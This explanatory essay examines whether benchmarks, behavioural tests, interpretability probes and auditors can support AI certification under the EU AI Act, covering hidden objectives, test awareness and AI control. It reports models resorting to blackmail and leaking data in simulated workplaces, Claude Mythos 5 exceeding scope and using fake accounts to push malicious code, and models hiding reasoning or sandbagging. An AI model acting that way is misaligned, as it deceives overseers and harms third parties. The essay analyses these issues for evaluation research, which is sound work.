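| Evidence from the real context of use | Tests without any CVs | A better benchmark, with employers' data |
| An impartial assessor | A public leaderboard | An accredited or designated body |
| A decision, with a right of appeal | Nothing | The same body |
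| Surveillance and withdrawal | Nothing | Test software for the repeat tests, the body for everything else |

COMPL-AI's mapping is thoughtful, but some of its tests measure something other than the legal duty. Article 13 requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state how accurate the system is. COMPL-AI covers this with tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding, so a more capable model gets a higher "transparency" score. A provider that sells an excellent model without documentation therefore scores higher than one that honestly documents a weak model, even though only the second provider meets the Article 13 requirement.

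Many duties also involve nothing a benchmark can measure. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) sorts the requirements for high-risk systems into those about AI risks, processes and documentation, and test scores can help mainly with the first group. Quériaux and colleagues point out that the principles in the preamble are non-binding, so even the leaderboard's column headings are not duties. Researchers can improve the mapping, but a certifier can't rely on it until someone with authority adopts it.

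COMPL-AI has no pass mark, so a score of 0.68 is neither a pass nor a fail. The BNP Paribas dashboard sorts scores into bands with boundaries at 0.40 and 0.70, which puts 0.68 just below the top band. Its developers call these boundaries policy choices rather than properties of the Act.

Setting a pass mark is difficult because it requires judging which mistakes matter. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2026) discusses a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. If two people in 1,000 have melanoma, an app that always answers "no melanoma" is also right 99.8% of the time. Judging the app by its accuracy means treating a missed cancer as no worse than a false alarm. The provider must also choose how to weigh several metrics, which data to measure them on, and what level is good enough.

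The Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" but does not define that level. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the coming European standard on accuracy to specify how providers should choose and document their metrics, but not where to set the threshold. Article 15(2) also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks for accuracy. In April 2026 it was still uncertain whether anyone was developing them.

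The vendor must next establish what the score describes. OpenAI has used the name "GPT-4 Turbo" for several successive versions. The 0.68 is also incomplete, because the team couldn't run every fairness benchmark on that model. Claude 3 Opus averages 0.82 in the paper but 0.89 in Reuters' article on the leaderboard's launch, *Exclusive-EU AI Act checker reveals Big Tech's compliance pitfalls* (2024). The most likely reason is that the two averages cover different sets of results, but a buyer can't confirm this.

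COMPL-AI is also changing. *COMPL-AI*, the project page from ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI, describes a second version that was in progress in March 2026, with newer benchmarks and different ways of scoring some of the old ones. It warns that scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable, even on the same benchmark. Good software can solve most of these problems. The bank's dashboard stores each result with the run that produced it, the revision of the test code and a digital fingerprint of the files.

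Evidence from the real context is harder to get. One of COMPL-AI's fairness tests measures whether a model's judgement of people's income depends on their sex, and another measures whether its recommendations change with a person's protected characteristics, but neither involves a CV. The vendor's software also adds instructions, filters and job criteria, any of which could introduce or remove bias. A better benchmark would test the whole product on paired CVs that resemble those of real applicants, but benchmark developers usually don't have real applicants' CVs, which employers hold.

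Anyone, including the vendor, can download and run COMPL-AI. The project page shows how to run only five samples of a test, which is a sensible way to check that the software works but would be very weak evidence of anything else. An outsider therefore has to control the official run or at least see its full record. LatticeFlow AI is independent of the big model developers, but it earns its money by helping companies evaluate AI, so it benefits when they worry about compliance. That interest doesn't make its scores wrong, but an accredited certifier would have to manage a similar one under written rules.

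A certifier also has to decide whether the evidence is sufficient and let the applicant contest the decision. Under Article 44 of the Act, providers can appeal against the decisions of notified bodies. A developer that disagrees with its place on a leaderboard has no comparable right. Appeals would be awkward for a benchmark, because the applicant will want to see the questions it failed and could then train on them. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) recommends that benchmark operators publish their procedures but protect the questions they are still using. An appeals panel could then inspect the disputed questions in confidence.

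Repeating the test is the step that suits benchmarks best. In *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, Marino and Lane (2026) argue that AI systems change so quickly that only automated checks will keep up. They imagine an "Inspector" program that finds breaches of the rules and a "Mechanic" program that repairs them. But they reject a single score like COMPL-AI's as the Inspector's output, because the Mechanic needs details such as which dataset breaks which provision. The Inspector would also need current, verifiable information on the system's intended use, data governance and human oversight, which is far more than a benchmark provides. Their paper only proposes a design, and even a working Inspector would not have the authority to withdraw a certificate.

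### How readers turn a leaderboard into a verdict

Few accounts of the COMPL-AI results repeated the paper's warning. When the project launched, INSAIT (2024) announced that several leading models "fall short of meeting regulatory requirements", with many scoring around 50% on cybersecurity and fairness. Reuters reported the scores as shortfalls against EU rules and added that companies could face fines of €35 million or 7% of turnover. Those are the Act's highest fines, and they apply to prohibited practices, not to weak scores on bias tests. Two months later, *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024) described the results as showing that no model was "fully compliant". The COMPL-AI paper contributed to this reading, since it contains much the same statement a few pages after its warning.

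LatticeFlow AI's *COMPL-AI Identifies Critical Compliance Gaps in DeepSeek Models* (February 2025) reports tests of two small models that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had made from other companies' models. The two models ranked lowest on the leaderboard for cybersecurity and below average for bias. INSAIT presented the same results as "regulatory flaws". But some model always ranks lowest, even if all of them are good enough, and nobody had defined what counted as good enough. The duties behind the benchmarks had also not yet begun to apply. Those for general-purpose models started in August 2025, and those for systems like the CV software start in December 2027.

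Readers can easily mistake a COMPL-AI score for a finding of compliance. The leaderboard has "compliance" in its title and the AI Act's terms above its columns, so someone who reads 0.46 there will probably take it as a failing grade. "Model test scores, sorted by AI Act topic" would be a more accurate title. The Commission welcomed COMPL-AI as a "first step" in translating the Act into technical requirements. A hurried reader may mistake this for approval, although Reuters also reported that the Commission can't verify external tools. The project page of March 2026 calls COMPL-AI "compliance-centered" and doesn't repeat the paper's warning.

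In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) grade AI developers from F- to A+ on four risks taken from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. They asked 21 people to explore the dashboard and fill in a questionnaire. Twenty said they understood what a score represents, but only ten said they understood what it does not represent. The sample is small, and participants judged their own understanding, so the true figures may be worse. Although their public code repository is named "certificate", Emmerson and colleagues state plainly that their index is not a complete measure of legal compliance.

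Questionnaires can mislead in the same way. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) examines 12 online tools that tell companies which of the Act's duties apply to them. It finds them useful as a starting point but warns that a poor one can give developers false confidence, and that early mistakes can affect which safeguards a company pays for and which records it keeps.

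### What public benchmarks leave out

For the most capable general-purpose models, the code of practice addresses much larger harms than biased rankings, such as cyberattacks or people losing control of an AI system. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) measured how much popular benchmarks cover these harms. They used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies that the code lists. The benchmarks included MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and BBQ, a test of social bias.

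To check the language model's sorting, human experts labelled 597 questions. The model's agreement with them was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is good enough to find large gaps, but not to trust every small count.

On average across the six benchmarks, 61.6% of the relevant questions concerned hallucination, meaning false statements presented as fact, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. One question can belong to several categories. Only 31 questions concerned offensive cyber capabilities, 17 concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and five concerned autonomy. None concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

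The large numbers are less reliable than the zeros. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, where the study treats any wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination, although the model may just lack the knowledge. The 115,700 questions attributed to MMLU seem to include about 100,000 practice questions from other datasets that come with the download, since the test itself has only about 14,000. The study also reports 88% coverage for harmful manipulation, but that figure includes questions on hallucination and bias, and only 642 questions concern manipulating, persuading or deceiving people.

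The main limitation of *Bench-2-CoP* is its choice of benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues selected public, general-purpose tests that big developers cite in their reports, plus one newer exam. They left out the specialised evaluations that developers run internally or commission from groups such as METR and Apollo, which do examine autonomy and evasion of oversight. The study therefore establishes that a company can't use its MMLU score as evidence that it has assessed these risks, but not that nobody tests for them.

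The public gap has also narrowed. The index by Emmerson and colleagues uses 1,188 questions from 19 public benchmarks and covers all four of the code's main risks, including loss of control. Coverage is still uneven, and about 300 questions per risk is not many for dangers this varied. The team also relied on its own judgement to link each benchmark to a legal risk, and accepts that other experts may disagree.

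### Faults that remain when the topic is right

A benchmark can cover the right subject and still be poor evidence, most simply because the model may have seen the answers. Developers train models on huge amounts of web text, which can include published test questions. Suppose a model would answer 60% of new questions correctly but has memorised the answers to 30% of the test. It will get all of those right and 60% of the rest, for a score of 72%.

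Outsiders can rarely measure how much training on benchmark data affects a given model's score, because developers keep their training data secret. Prandi and colleagues cite OpenAI's report on GPT-4, in which OpenAI acknowledges training the model on data from two mathematics benchmarks. OpenAI used the practice questions and not the test questions, but a model trained this way may still do better on the test than on other mathematics. Emmerson and colleagues count only reworded versions of the questions in their totals, which makes memorised answers less useful.

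Rewording causes its own problem, because models can be surprisingly sensitive to it. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 160 dangerous requests from AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark based on government rules and company policies. Each request was presented in 20 formats that changed details such as letter case but not the content. For most models, the safety score differed by at least five percentage points between the best and worst formats, and for Mixtral 8x7B by as much as 20. Some of this could be chance, but about a quarter of the paired comparisons between formats were statistically significant, compared with the about 5% expected from chance alone.

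Stanovsky and colleagues contrast this with crash tests. A car that protects its driver at 100 km/h should also do so at lower speeds, because engineers understand the physics. No comparable theory links a model's answer to one prompt with its answer to another. They conclude that approval based on benchmarks will certify unsafe systems, and propose relying on human oversight and audits of real outputs instead. Their conclusion is slightly too strong, because the models in their experiment were small or medium-sized, and a certifier could require tests in many formats and apply its limit to the worst result. But no certifier could try every wording, and there would be little reason to assume the untested ones are safe.

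In their index, Emmerson and colleagues test each question in four reworded versions and in a longer scenario where the model works on a task under pressure. When they count only the worst result for each question, scores fall by 14 to 37 points out of 100. Part of that fall is arithmetic, because the worst of several results can't be higher than their average. A human checker also judged that only 83% of a sample of altered questions still tested the original harm.

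That last figure is an example of doubtful validity, where a test doesn't measure what its name suggests. COMPL-AI's perfect privacy scores are a clearer example, because a test that never detects memorised data can't show that a model protects anyone's privacy.

Benchmarks also wear out as models improve. Esposito and Zhang describe this with a simple formula for how well a question distinguishes between models:

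d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the question's difficulty, c is the ability of the best models, and z is how far the question has leaked, from 0 to 1. The function φ is highest when its input is zero, so a question is most useful when its difficulty matches the models' ability. As c rises, the models answer every easy question correctly and the benchmark becomes saturated. Saturated or leaked questions add almost nothing to a comparison between models. COMPL-AI was already close to saturation on well-being in 2024, when all 12 models scored between 0.96 and 0.99.

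Saturation is a bigger problem for leaderboards than for certificates. If every new car passes a crash test, buyers can't use the test to identify the safest car, but it can still keep dangerous ones off the road. Likewise, a certifier could keep using a benchmark that every leading model passes, provided that the pass mark matches a real requirement and the questions haven't leaked.

A safety score may mostly reflect a model's general capability. Guldimann and colleagues found that smaller models tended to do badly on robustness and safety. In the Llama 3 family, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.62 and the 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.69. The same company made both, so a buyer who took the higher score as a sign of a more careful developer would be mistaken.

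A more capable model can also do more harm when it misbehaves. Emmerson and colleagues let users adjust for this with the formula s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w, in which s is the safety score, c is capability and w is the weight given to capability. Suppose a strong model has s = 80 and c = 60, and a weak one has s = 70 and c = 20. The strong model leads by 80 to 70 when w is 0, but the weak one leads by 75 to 57 when w is 0.5. The evidence is the same in both cases, so anyone who wants to certify either model has to defend a choice of w.

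### What a benchmark can refute

A certificate needs evidence for every requirement, but benchmarks are still useful because a single good test can refute a claim. If the CV vendor declares that names never influence its ranking, one pair of CVs that differ only in the name and that the software repeatedly ranks differently proves the vendor wrong. The argument by Stanovsky and colleagues also relies on refutation. They made sound use of a benchmark to show that supposedly safe models would give dangerous advice.

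Claims with a numerical limit take more data both to refute and to support. If the limit is 5% of pairs and an authority finds 8 changes in 100, the vendor could plausibly blame bad luck, because software that exactly met the limit would do at least that badly about 13% of the time. Bad luck would not be a credible explanation for 80 changes in 1,000.

The reply works only when the claim is specific and the test measures what is claimed. A score of 0.68 cannot refute a claim of "an appropriate level of accuracy". If a model makes biased guesses about people's income, an employer has reason to worry about how it would treat CVs, but the vendor can fairly object that its product does a different task. The vendor should then have to produce a better test, which would already be progress.

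Benchmarks are also useful for comparisons, if the tester treats every model the same way. The most informative part of LatticeFlow AI's announcement compared the DeepSeek models with the models DeepSeek had made them from. On the same tests, DeepSeek's versions were more biased and easier to hijack than the originals but produced less toxic text. A company choosing between them can use that result without a pass mark or legal interpretation. Comparisons across different test versions, settings or averaging methods are much less reliable.

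Authorities could use benchmarks to decide which vendors to investigate first. In the earlier example, they had to catch about one careless vendor in six to make skipping bias tests unprofitable, which is a lot of inspections for a small team. With access to the products, the team could run the same unpublished set of paired CVs on all of them and demand full documentation from the vendors with the worst results. Some of those vendors would conform to the Act. Since the authority would base its decision on the whole file rather than the score, a false alarm would mean some extra time and paperwork for them but wouldn't take their product off the market.

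## Which safety claims behavioural tests cannot support

Fair rankings in a test, however many, cannot prove that CV-screening software stays fair when nobody is testing it. This is still a fairly remote worry for the CV vendor, but it is a harder problem for developers of the most capable models, who want to be able to say that a model has no hidden objective. A hidden objective is a goal that the developer never intended and that the model pursues without revealing it.

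Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that behavioural tests, however well run, can't support these claims. A behavioural test is any test in which someone gives a model inputs and observes its outputs, so the argument applies to red teaming as well as benchmarks.

### Presence, bounds and absence

Behavioural tests can show that a model has a capability, such as breaking into a computer, if it does so during the test. They can also show that a bias stays within bounds if the tester can say which inputs matter and sample them fairly, as with the paired CVs.

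Behavioural tests cannot establish that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during testing can produce exactly the same results as a model that doesn't have one. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software recognised the test and cut emissions while it lasted. Unleaked questions and better scoring fix the ordinary faults of benchmarks, but they wouldn't have detected that software.

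Behavioural tests can partly support claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability. A model that fails to design a pathogen may not know how, may have received a poor prompt, or may be underperforming on purpose. Seth and Sankarapu accept tests as evidence for narrow limits on capability but not for limits on catastrophic capability, and the line between the two isn't sharp.

They call a safety claim "fragile" if it meets either of two conditions:

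- An independent party can't reproducibly check the claim under comparable conditions.
- The structure of the evidence doesn't support the step from the evidence to the claim.

A safety claim may be true even if behavioural tests cannot support it. For example, it might be true that no model on sale has a hidden objective, but a clean test record would still be poor evidence for that.

### How much a pass is worth

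Suppose that an assessor puts the chance of a hidden objective at 5%. A model that conceals one passes the tests 90% of the time, and a clean model passes 99% of the time. Out of 1,000 such models, 50 have a hidden objective, and 45 of those pass. About 940 of the 950 clean models also pass. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a model that passed has a hidden objective:

P(hidden | pass) = (0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.99) ≈ 4.6%

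The assessor started at 5%, so the pass has barely changed the estimate. The result depends mainly on how often concealment works. The table below keeps the prior chance at 5% and the clean model's pass rate at 99%.

| How often a concealing model passes | Chance of a hidden objective after a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5.0% | 5% |
| 90% | 4.6% | 34% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 72% |
| 20% | 1.1% | 81% |
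| 5% | 0.3% | 83% |

If concealment is usually detected, passing a test is good evidence. Failing one is informative even when concealment works 90% of the time, which is a good reason to keep running these tests.

Repeating the test helps only if each repeat could catch a model that passed the others. Ten passes on independent tests, each as good as the one in the example, would lower the chance to about 2.0%. But a model that passes because it recognises tests will probably recognise all ten, in which case ten passes provide no more evidence than one.

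The 5% and the 90% are both invented, and measuring the real figures would be difficult. Researchers can deliberately train a model to have a hidden objective and count how often the tests miss it, but a model that acquired its objective by accident might conceal it better or worse. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) relies partly on experience with adversarially designed training, and from this it concludes only that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment (roughly, a model working towards something its developer would object to) is "somewhat unlikely".

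Supporters of behavioural testing reply that regulators in aviation and medicine also rely on tests, combined into a structured argument called a safety case. Seth and Sankarapu agree that this works for claims that tests can settle. For other claims, they object that frontier models lack the well-understood physical limits of an aircraft. Stanovsky and colleagues make a similar objection about crash tests.

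### The review of 21 instruments

Seth and Sankarapu also reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks to see how much they depend on claims that outsiders can't check. The 21 include parts of the EU AI Act, Singapore's AI Verify and California's law on frontier models, SB-53.

For each instrument, they identified what developers are expected to do, what would have to be true of a model for this to be meaningful, and what evidence is acceptable. They then judged how much access to the model that evidence requires, on a five-level scale that begins with querying the model and reading its answers, and compared this with the access outside evaluators usually get. An instrument is green if evaluators can already check the claims behind it, amber if they could under special access arrangements, and red if they would need access that no independent evaluator has at scale.

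Three instruments were rated red, 16 amber and one, AI Verify, half green. A UN resolution received no colour. (The paper's text mentions four red rows, apparently because it counts one vetoed Californian bill twice.) AI Verify did best because it mostly covers properties that tests can measure, such as robustness to specified inputs.

Some of the coding is subjective. SB-53 requires developers to produce a transparency report on catastrophic risks and to report critical incidents promptly. Seth and Sankarapu infer that the transparency report is meaningful only if the developer can establish the absence of things like hidden objectives, so they colour the law red. But a developer could also write a meaningful report stating that it doesn't know whether they are absent.

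The colours don't follow from the paper's formal rule either. Under that rule, an instrument is green if evaluators have at least the access that its accepted evidence assumes. Eight of the amber instruments assume only the ability to query the model, which evaluators have, so the rule would make them green. Seth and Sankarapu made them amber because they judged that queries couldn't settle some of the claims behind these instruments. They may well be right, but that judgement is the paper's main argument, so the tally isn't independent evidence for it.

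The paper also acknowledges that only four of its 21 rows were checked against the primary legal text, and that the rest rely on summaries. Even if the five most debatable amber rows were recoded, 17 of the 21 instruments would still have a gap for at least one type of claim.

They also concede that part of the gap may be deliberate, since regulators who can't verify outcomes often ask for documented processes instead. The EU AI Act, for instance, does not require the CV vendor to prove that its model has no hidden objective. It is a mistake to present the vendor's documents as proof that it has none.

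### Models that recognise tests

The Bayes example matters in practice because there is now a fair amount of evidence that models can sometimes tell a test from real use. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which models from several developers, placed in simulated workplaces, resorted to blackmail or leaked information when their goals conflicted with the company's. The models also distinguished test settings from real ones.

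In a more recent case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, as was then usual in the institute's hacking tests, and ran without the safeguards Anthropic applies to its generally released models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

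Nine runs are enough to show that Mythos 5 can do this and sometimes does. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was due to better training or the models' awareness of being tested. Both explanations predict the same good results, so repeating the same tests won't resolve the disagreement.

Evaluators can look for signs that a model knows it is being tested in the reasoning it writes before answering, but this method is becoming less dependable. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. If a model never writes "this looks like a test", it may have failed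 to notice the test or noticed without writing it down.

Anthropic acknowledges in its risk report that test awareness may be more common than it believes, but argues that this only partly undermines its assessments. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in his blog commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* that it undermines them much more if the model is dangerously misaligned. The Bayes example supports his objection because the result depends on how often a model with something to hide passes, and the average model's behaviour in tests may be a poor guide to that.

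### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In October 2026 the evaluation group METR published an outside opinion on one section of that report, in which Anthropic argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. The section makes eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that unknown misalignment is unlikely, and that Anthropic would probably limit the harm.

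According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic defines misalignment as a property of a model's internal computation that need not be observable. A model that schemes internally counts as misaligned even if its output looks harmless, so tests of output alone can't settle whether a model is misaligned. Mowshowitz adds that many of Anthropic's later claims fail if its first claim is false, as Anthropic acknowledges. The evidence for the first claim is largely that the models did badly in tests of hiding their reasoning and actions, but a model that was good at hiding might do badly on purpose. Mowshowitz still thinks the claim is probably true for now.

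In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes tentatively agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If those methods would produce a low estimate even when the risk was higher, the low estimate is weak evidence that the risk is low.

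The reviewers also read examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Mowshowitz raises a similar doubt with a public example. In one evaluation, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites three times. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

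METR's review was outside scrutiny but not certification, because nobody had set a standard of evidence that the report had to meet, and METR issued no certificate that it could later suspend. The reviewers describe their work as "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part but did neither, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's check.

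### Why reservations can be worth more than a pass

If METR could only have passed or failed the claim that risk was low, it would presumably have passed it, and readers wouldn't have learned that the pass depended mainly on what the models couldn't yet do.

Because METR's opinion was based on models' limited capabilities, it weakens with every more capable model. Better evidence of alignment might have justified some confidence in the next model too. By December, Lindsey was reporting that Mythos 5.2 had become much better at unwritten reasoning, and the August report's conclusion had depended partly on models lacking that skill. A certificate valid for three years would therefore have been a poor way to express METR's view.

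A second METR review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A single verdict on whether risk was low would have left out that possibility.

A buyer with 20 suppliers can't study 20 opinions of this sort, and a company can quote only the favourable parts. Readers may also be unable to check the reasoning. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

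Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can disagree with them and tell good evaluators from lenient ones. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, also thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and companies' safety claims are too vague to confirm or refute. Cotra therefore thinks outside investigators should mostly produce new evidence, as scientists do, rather than check a company's case line by line.

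### Deeper access

One reply to Seth and Sankarapu is that assessors should see more than a model's answers, and this is starting to happen. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors, and that the company would have no veto over publication of their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*). The October review was done under the older terms. METR's experience suggests that access matters. In its June progress report, METR (2026) credits deeper access and broader analysis with letting it bound the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

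Access helps most with facts that exist somewhere in the company, such as what the monitors missed or how staff trained the model. It doesn't necessarily reveal what a model is "trying" to do, because the company may not know either. Seth and Sankarapu add that evaluators still produce mostly behavioural evidence, and that even someone with the full weights would struggle to interpret them, because models store many overlapping concepts in the same components.

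### Evidence from inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to find out what a model is computing instead of inferring it from its answers. One of their simplest tools is the linear probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations to recognise features such as deception. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses with a 1% false-alarm rate.

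If a probe caught 95% of models with hidden objectives, a clean result would lower the chance of a hidden objective in the Bayes example from 5% to about 0.3%. But the experiments measured the share of deceptive responses the probes caught, not the share of deceptive models, and the researchers knew which responses were deceptive. A probe might miss a hidden objective that is inactive during the test, or a kind of deception that looks different inside the model.

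Seth and Sankarapu propose a pilot that combines three kinds of internal evidence:

- A linear probe detects when the model is dealing with the relevant kind of request.
- Activation patching replaces some of the model's internal activations with those from another input, to find the components that cause the behaviour.
- A comparison of the model before and after safety training checks whether the mechanism emerged during that training.

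An independent verifier would repeat each analysis in a secure computing environment, apply minimum thresholds fixed in advance, and publish the result even if the developer's findings didn't hold up. Seth and Sankarapu hope that by 2028 a developer could include a certificate from such a verifier in its submission under the EU AI Act.

The protocol is unusually concrete, but it can't establish the claim that motivates the paper, that a model has no hidden objective. It covers only properties that a verifier can check on a set of unseen prompts, such as whether a model refuses to help make biological weapons. The easier parts are feasible today for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but full patching of models above 405 billion is still only a goal. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that developers could train models to produce favourable probe results, but hope that three kinds of evidence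 will be harder to game than one.

People who build interpretability tools are cautious about them. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, quoted in *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026), is optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little". *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) describes how Nanda's team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering of models to work on problems where it can measure progress. Lindsey announced a similar shift at Anthropic in December 2026. Anthropic already uses interpretability tools in the monitors it runs on its models, but Lindsey's team says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

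A certifier shouldn't treat a clean probe result as proof that the probed property is absent. Internal evidence is most useful when it fails in different circumstances from behavioural tests. A model that recognises a test may behave perfectly, but the recognition might still be visible inside it. If it is, the assessor would know to discount the pass. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda names Anthropic's work on test awareness inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influential case study.

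Seth and Sankarapu say they would substantially revise their position if evaluators began routinely catching hidden objectives before release without using internal evidence, or if pilots showed that internal evidence is no better than good behavioural tests at distinguishing aligned models from cleverly misaligned ones.

### Narrower claims

The remaining option is for a developer to make a weaker claim, stating what the model did in specified tests and what its safeguards would prevent if it had a hidden objective. Researchers in AI control work on the second part. They design the permissions and monitoring around a model so that the risk stays bounded whether or not the model is misaligned. An assessor can check such a claim by trying to get past the safeguards, but the result holds only while the developer keeps them in place. Neither claim establishes whether the model itself is misaligned,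 which matters if, for instance, other companies will run it without those safeguards.

Narrower claims are probably enough for the CV vendor. The vendor can block the software from using the internet or sending email, so that the worst it can do is rank people badly, and bad rankings can be measured in ordinary use. Economists have long measured discrimination by sending employers fictitious applications. With an employer's agreement, an authority could similarly add paired CVs to the real applications. If the CVs are realistic, little in the software's input would distinguish the test from ordinary use.

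## Whether auditors and certifiers can be relied on

Few employers will test the software by adding paired CVs to the applications they receive. Most will rely on an auditor or certifier, and in most schemes the vendor chooses and pays it.

Supporters of certification think accreditation and reputation keep auditors and certifiers honest. Critics expect a body that depends on its clients' fees to become more lenient over time. They also worry that a lenient audit does more harm than no audit, because it makes weak practices look credible.

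The risk of scandal may deter a certifier from keeping one unfit client but not from being lenient in general. Suppose a certifier has 200 clients, makes a profit of €5,000 a year on each, and would lose five years' profit, or €5 million, in a scandal. Keeping one unfit client isn't worth the risk if the yearly chance of exposure is above 0.1%. But if a reputation for easy audits would attract 100 more clients, general leniency would earn an extra €500,000 a year, which is worth the risk unless the yearly chance of exposure is above 10%.

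A lenient auditor is unlikely to be exposed, because certification bodies keep most of their findings confidential. ISO/IEC 42006 rules out two ways of being lenient, advising clients and shortening audits, but certification bodies still have a reason to be lenient because their clients pay them.

### Privacy seals on websites

TRUSTe sold a seal that websites displayed to reassure visitors about privacy. Edelman argues in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* that certifiers issued such seals without substantial checks, which attracted the sites that most needed to look trustworthy. Edelman's summary, *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, covers more than 500,000 popular sites. SiteAdvisor, a service that rated website safety, judged 5.4% of the TRUSTe-certified sites untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. The gap remained after Edelman controlled for each site's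 popularity and, roughly, its type.

Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. A more serious reservation is that TRUSTe's seal and SiteAdvisor's ratings measured different things. TRUSTe's standards covered the use of personal information, so a site could meet them and still be unsafe in other ways. Most visitors probably thought the seal meant more than that.

TRUSTe (2006) replied that its process was rigorous because, on average, 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and every certified site had to change something first. Both sets of figures can be right. If TRUSTe rejected 120 of 1,000 applicants, and 5.4% of the remaining 880 were untrustworthy, it certified about 48 untrustworthy sites. Even if all 120 rejected sites were trustworthy, 4.8% of applicants would have been untrustworthy, nearly double the share among sites without a seal. TRUSTe may have improved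 many of the sites it certified and still certified a group less trustworthy than average.

Not every scheme attracts the wrong applicants. Edelman contrasts TRUSTe with a competing seal, BBBOnline, which was somewhat stricter. The ISO 14001 studies that Cihon and colleagues collected also linked certification to better environmental practice. An ISO 14001 auditor visits the company, so a careless applicant has to do some work to pass. A certifier's rejection rate therefore depends heavily on who applies and what they have to change, which makes it weak evidence of the certifier's rigour.

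### Breast implants and the Schmitt ruling

Auditors who visit can also miss a fraud. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants from industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards. *Comfort for notified body in breast implant case* (2017), a note by the London barristers Brick Court Chambers, explains that PIP had appointed TÜV Rheinland as its notified body to audit its quality system. The French authorities discovered the silicone in 2010. Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, had them removed. PIP was insolvent by then, so she sued TÜV Rheinland.

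An auditor of a quality system can find a good procedure for buying medical silicone, and records of its use, while the factory fills the implants with a different material. The German courts asked whether EU law required the notified body to check more than these documents.

The case reached the EU's highest court as *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (C-219/15, 2017). The European Court of Justice held that, under the medical-devices directive, a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine the devices or examine the manufacturer's business records. The Court's Advocate General, who advises it before it rules, had said that a body put on notice that a device may be defective must do everything necessary to find out whether its certification can stand (European Court of Justice, 2016). The judgment leaves room for this narrower duty because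 it rejects only a general one. But a manufacturer that hides its fraud well gives the notified body no warning signs, so it may never trigger that duty.

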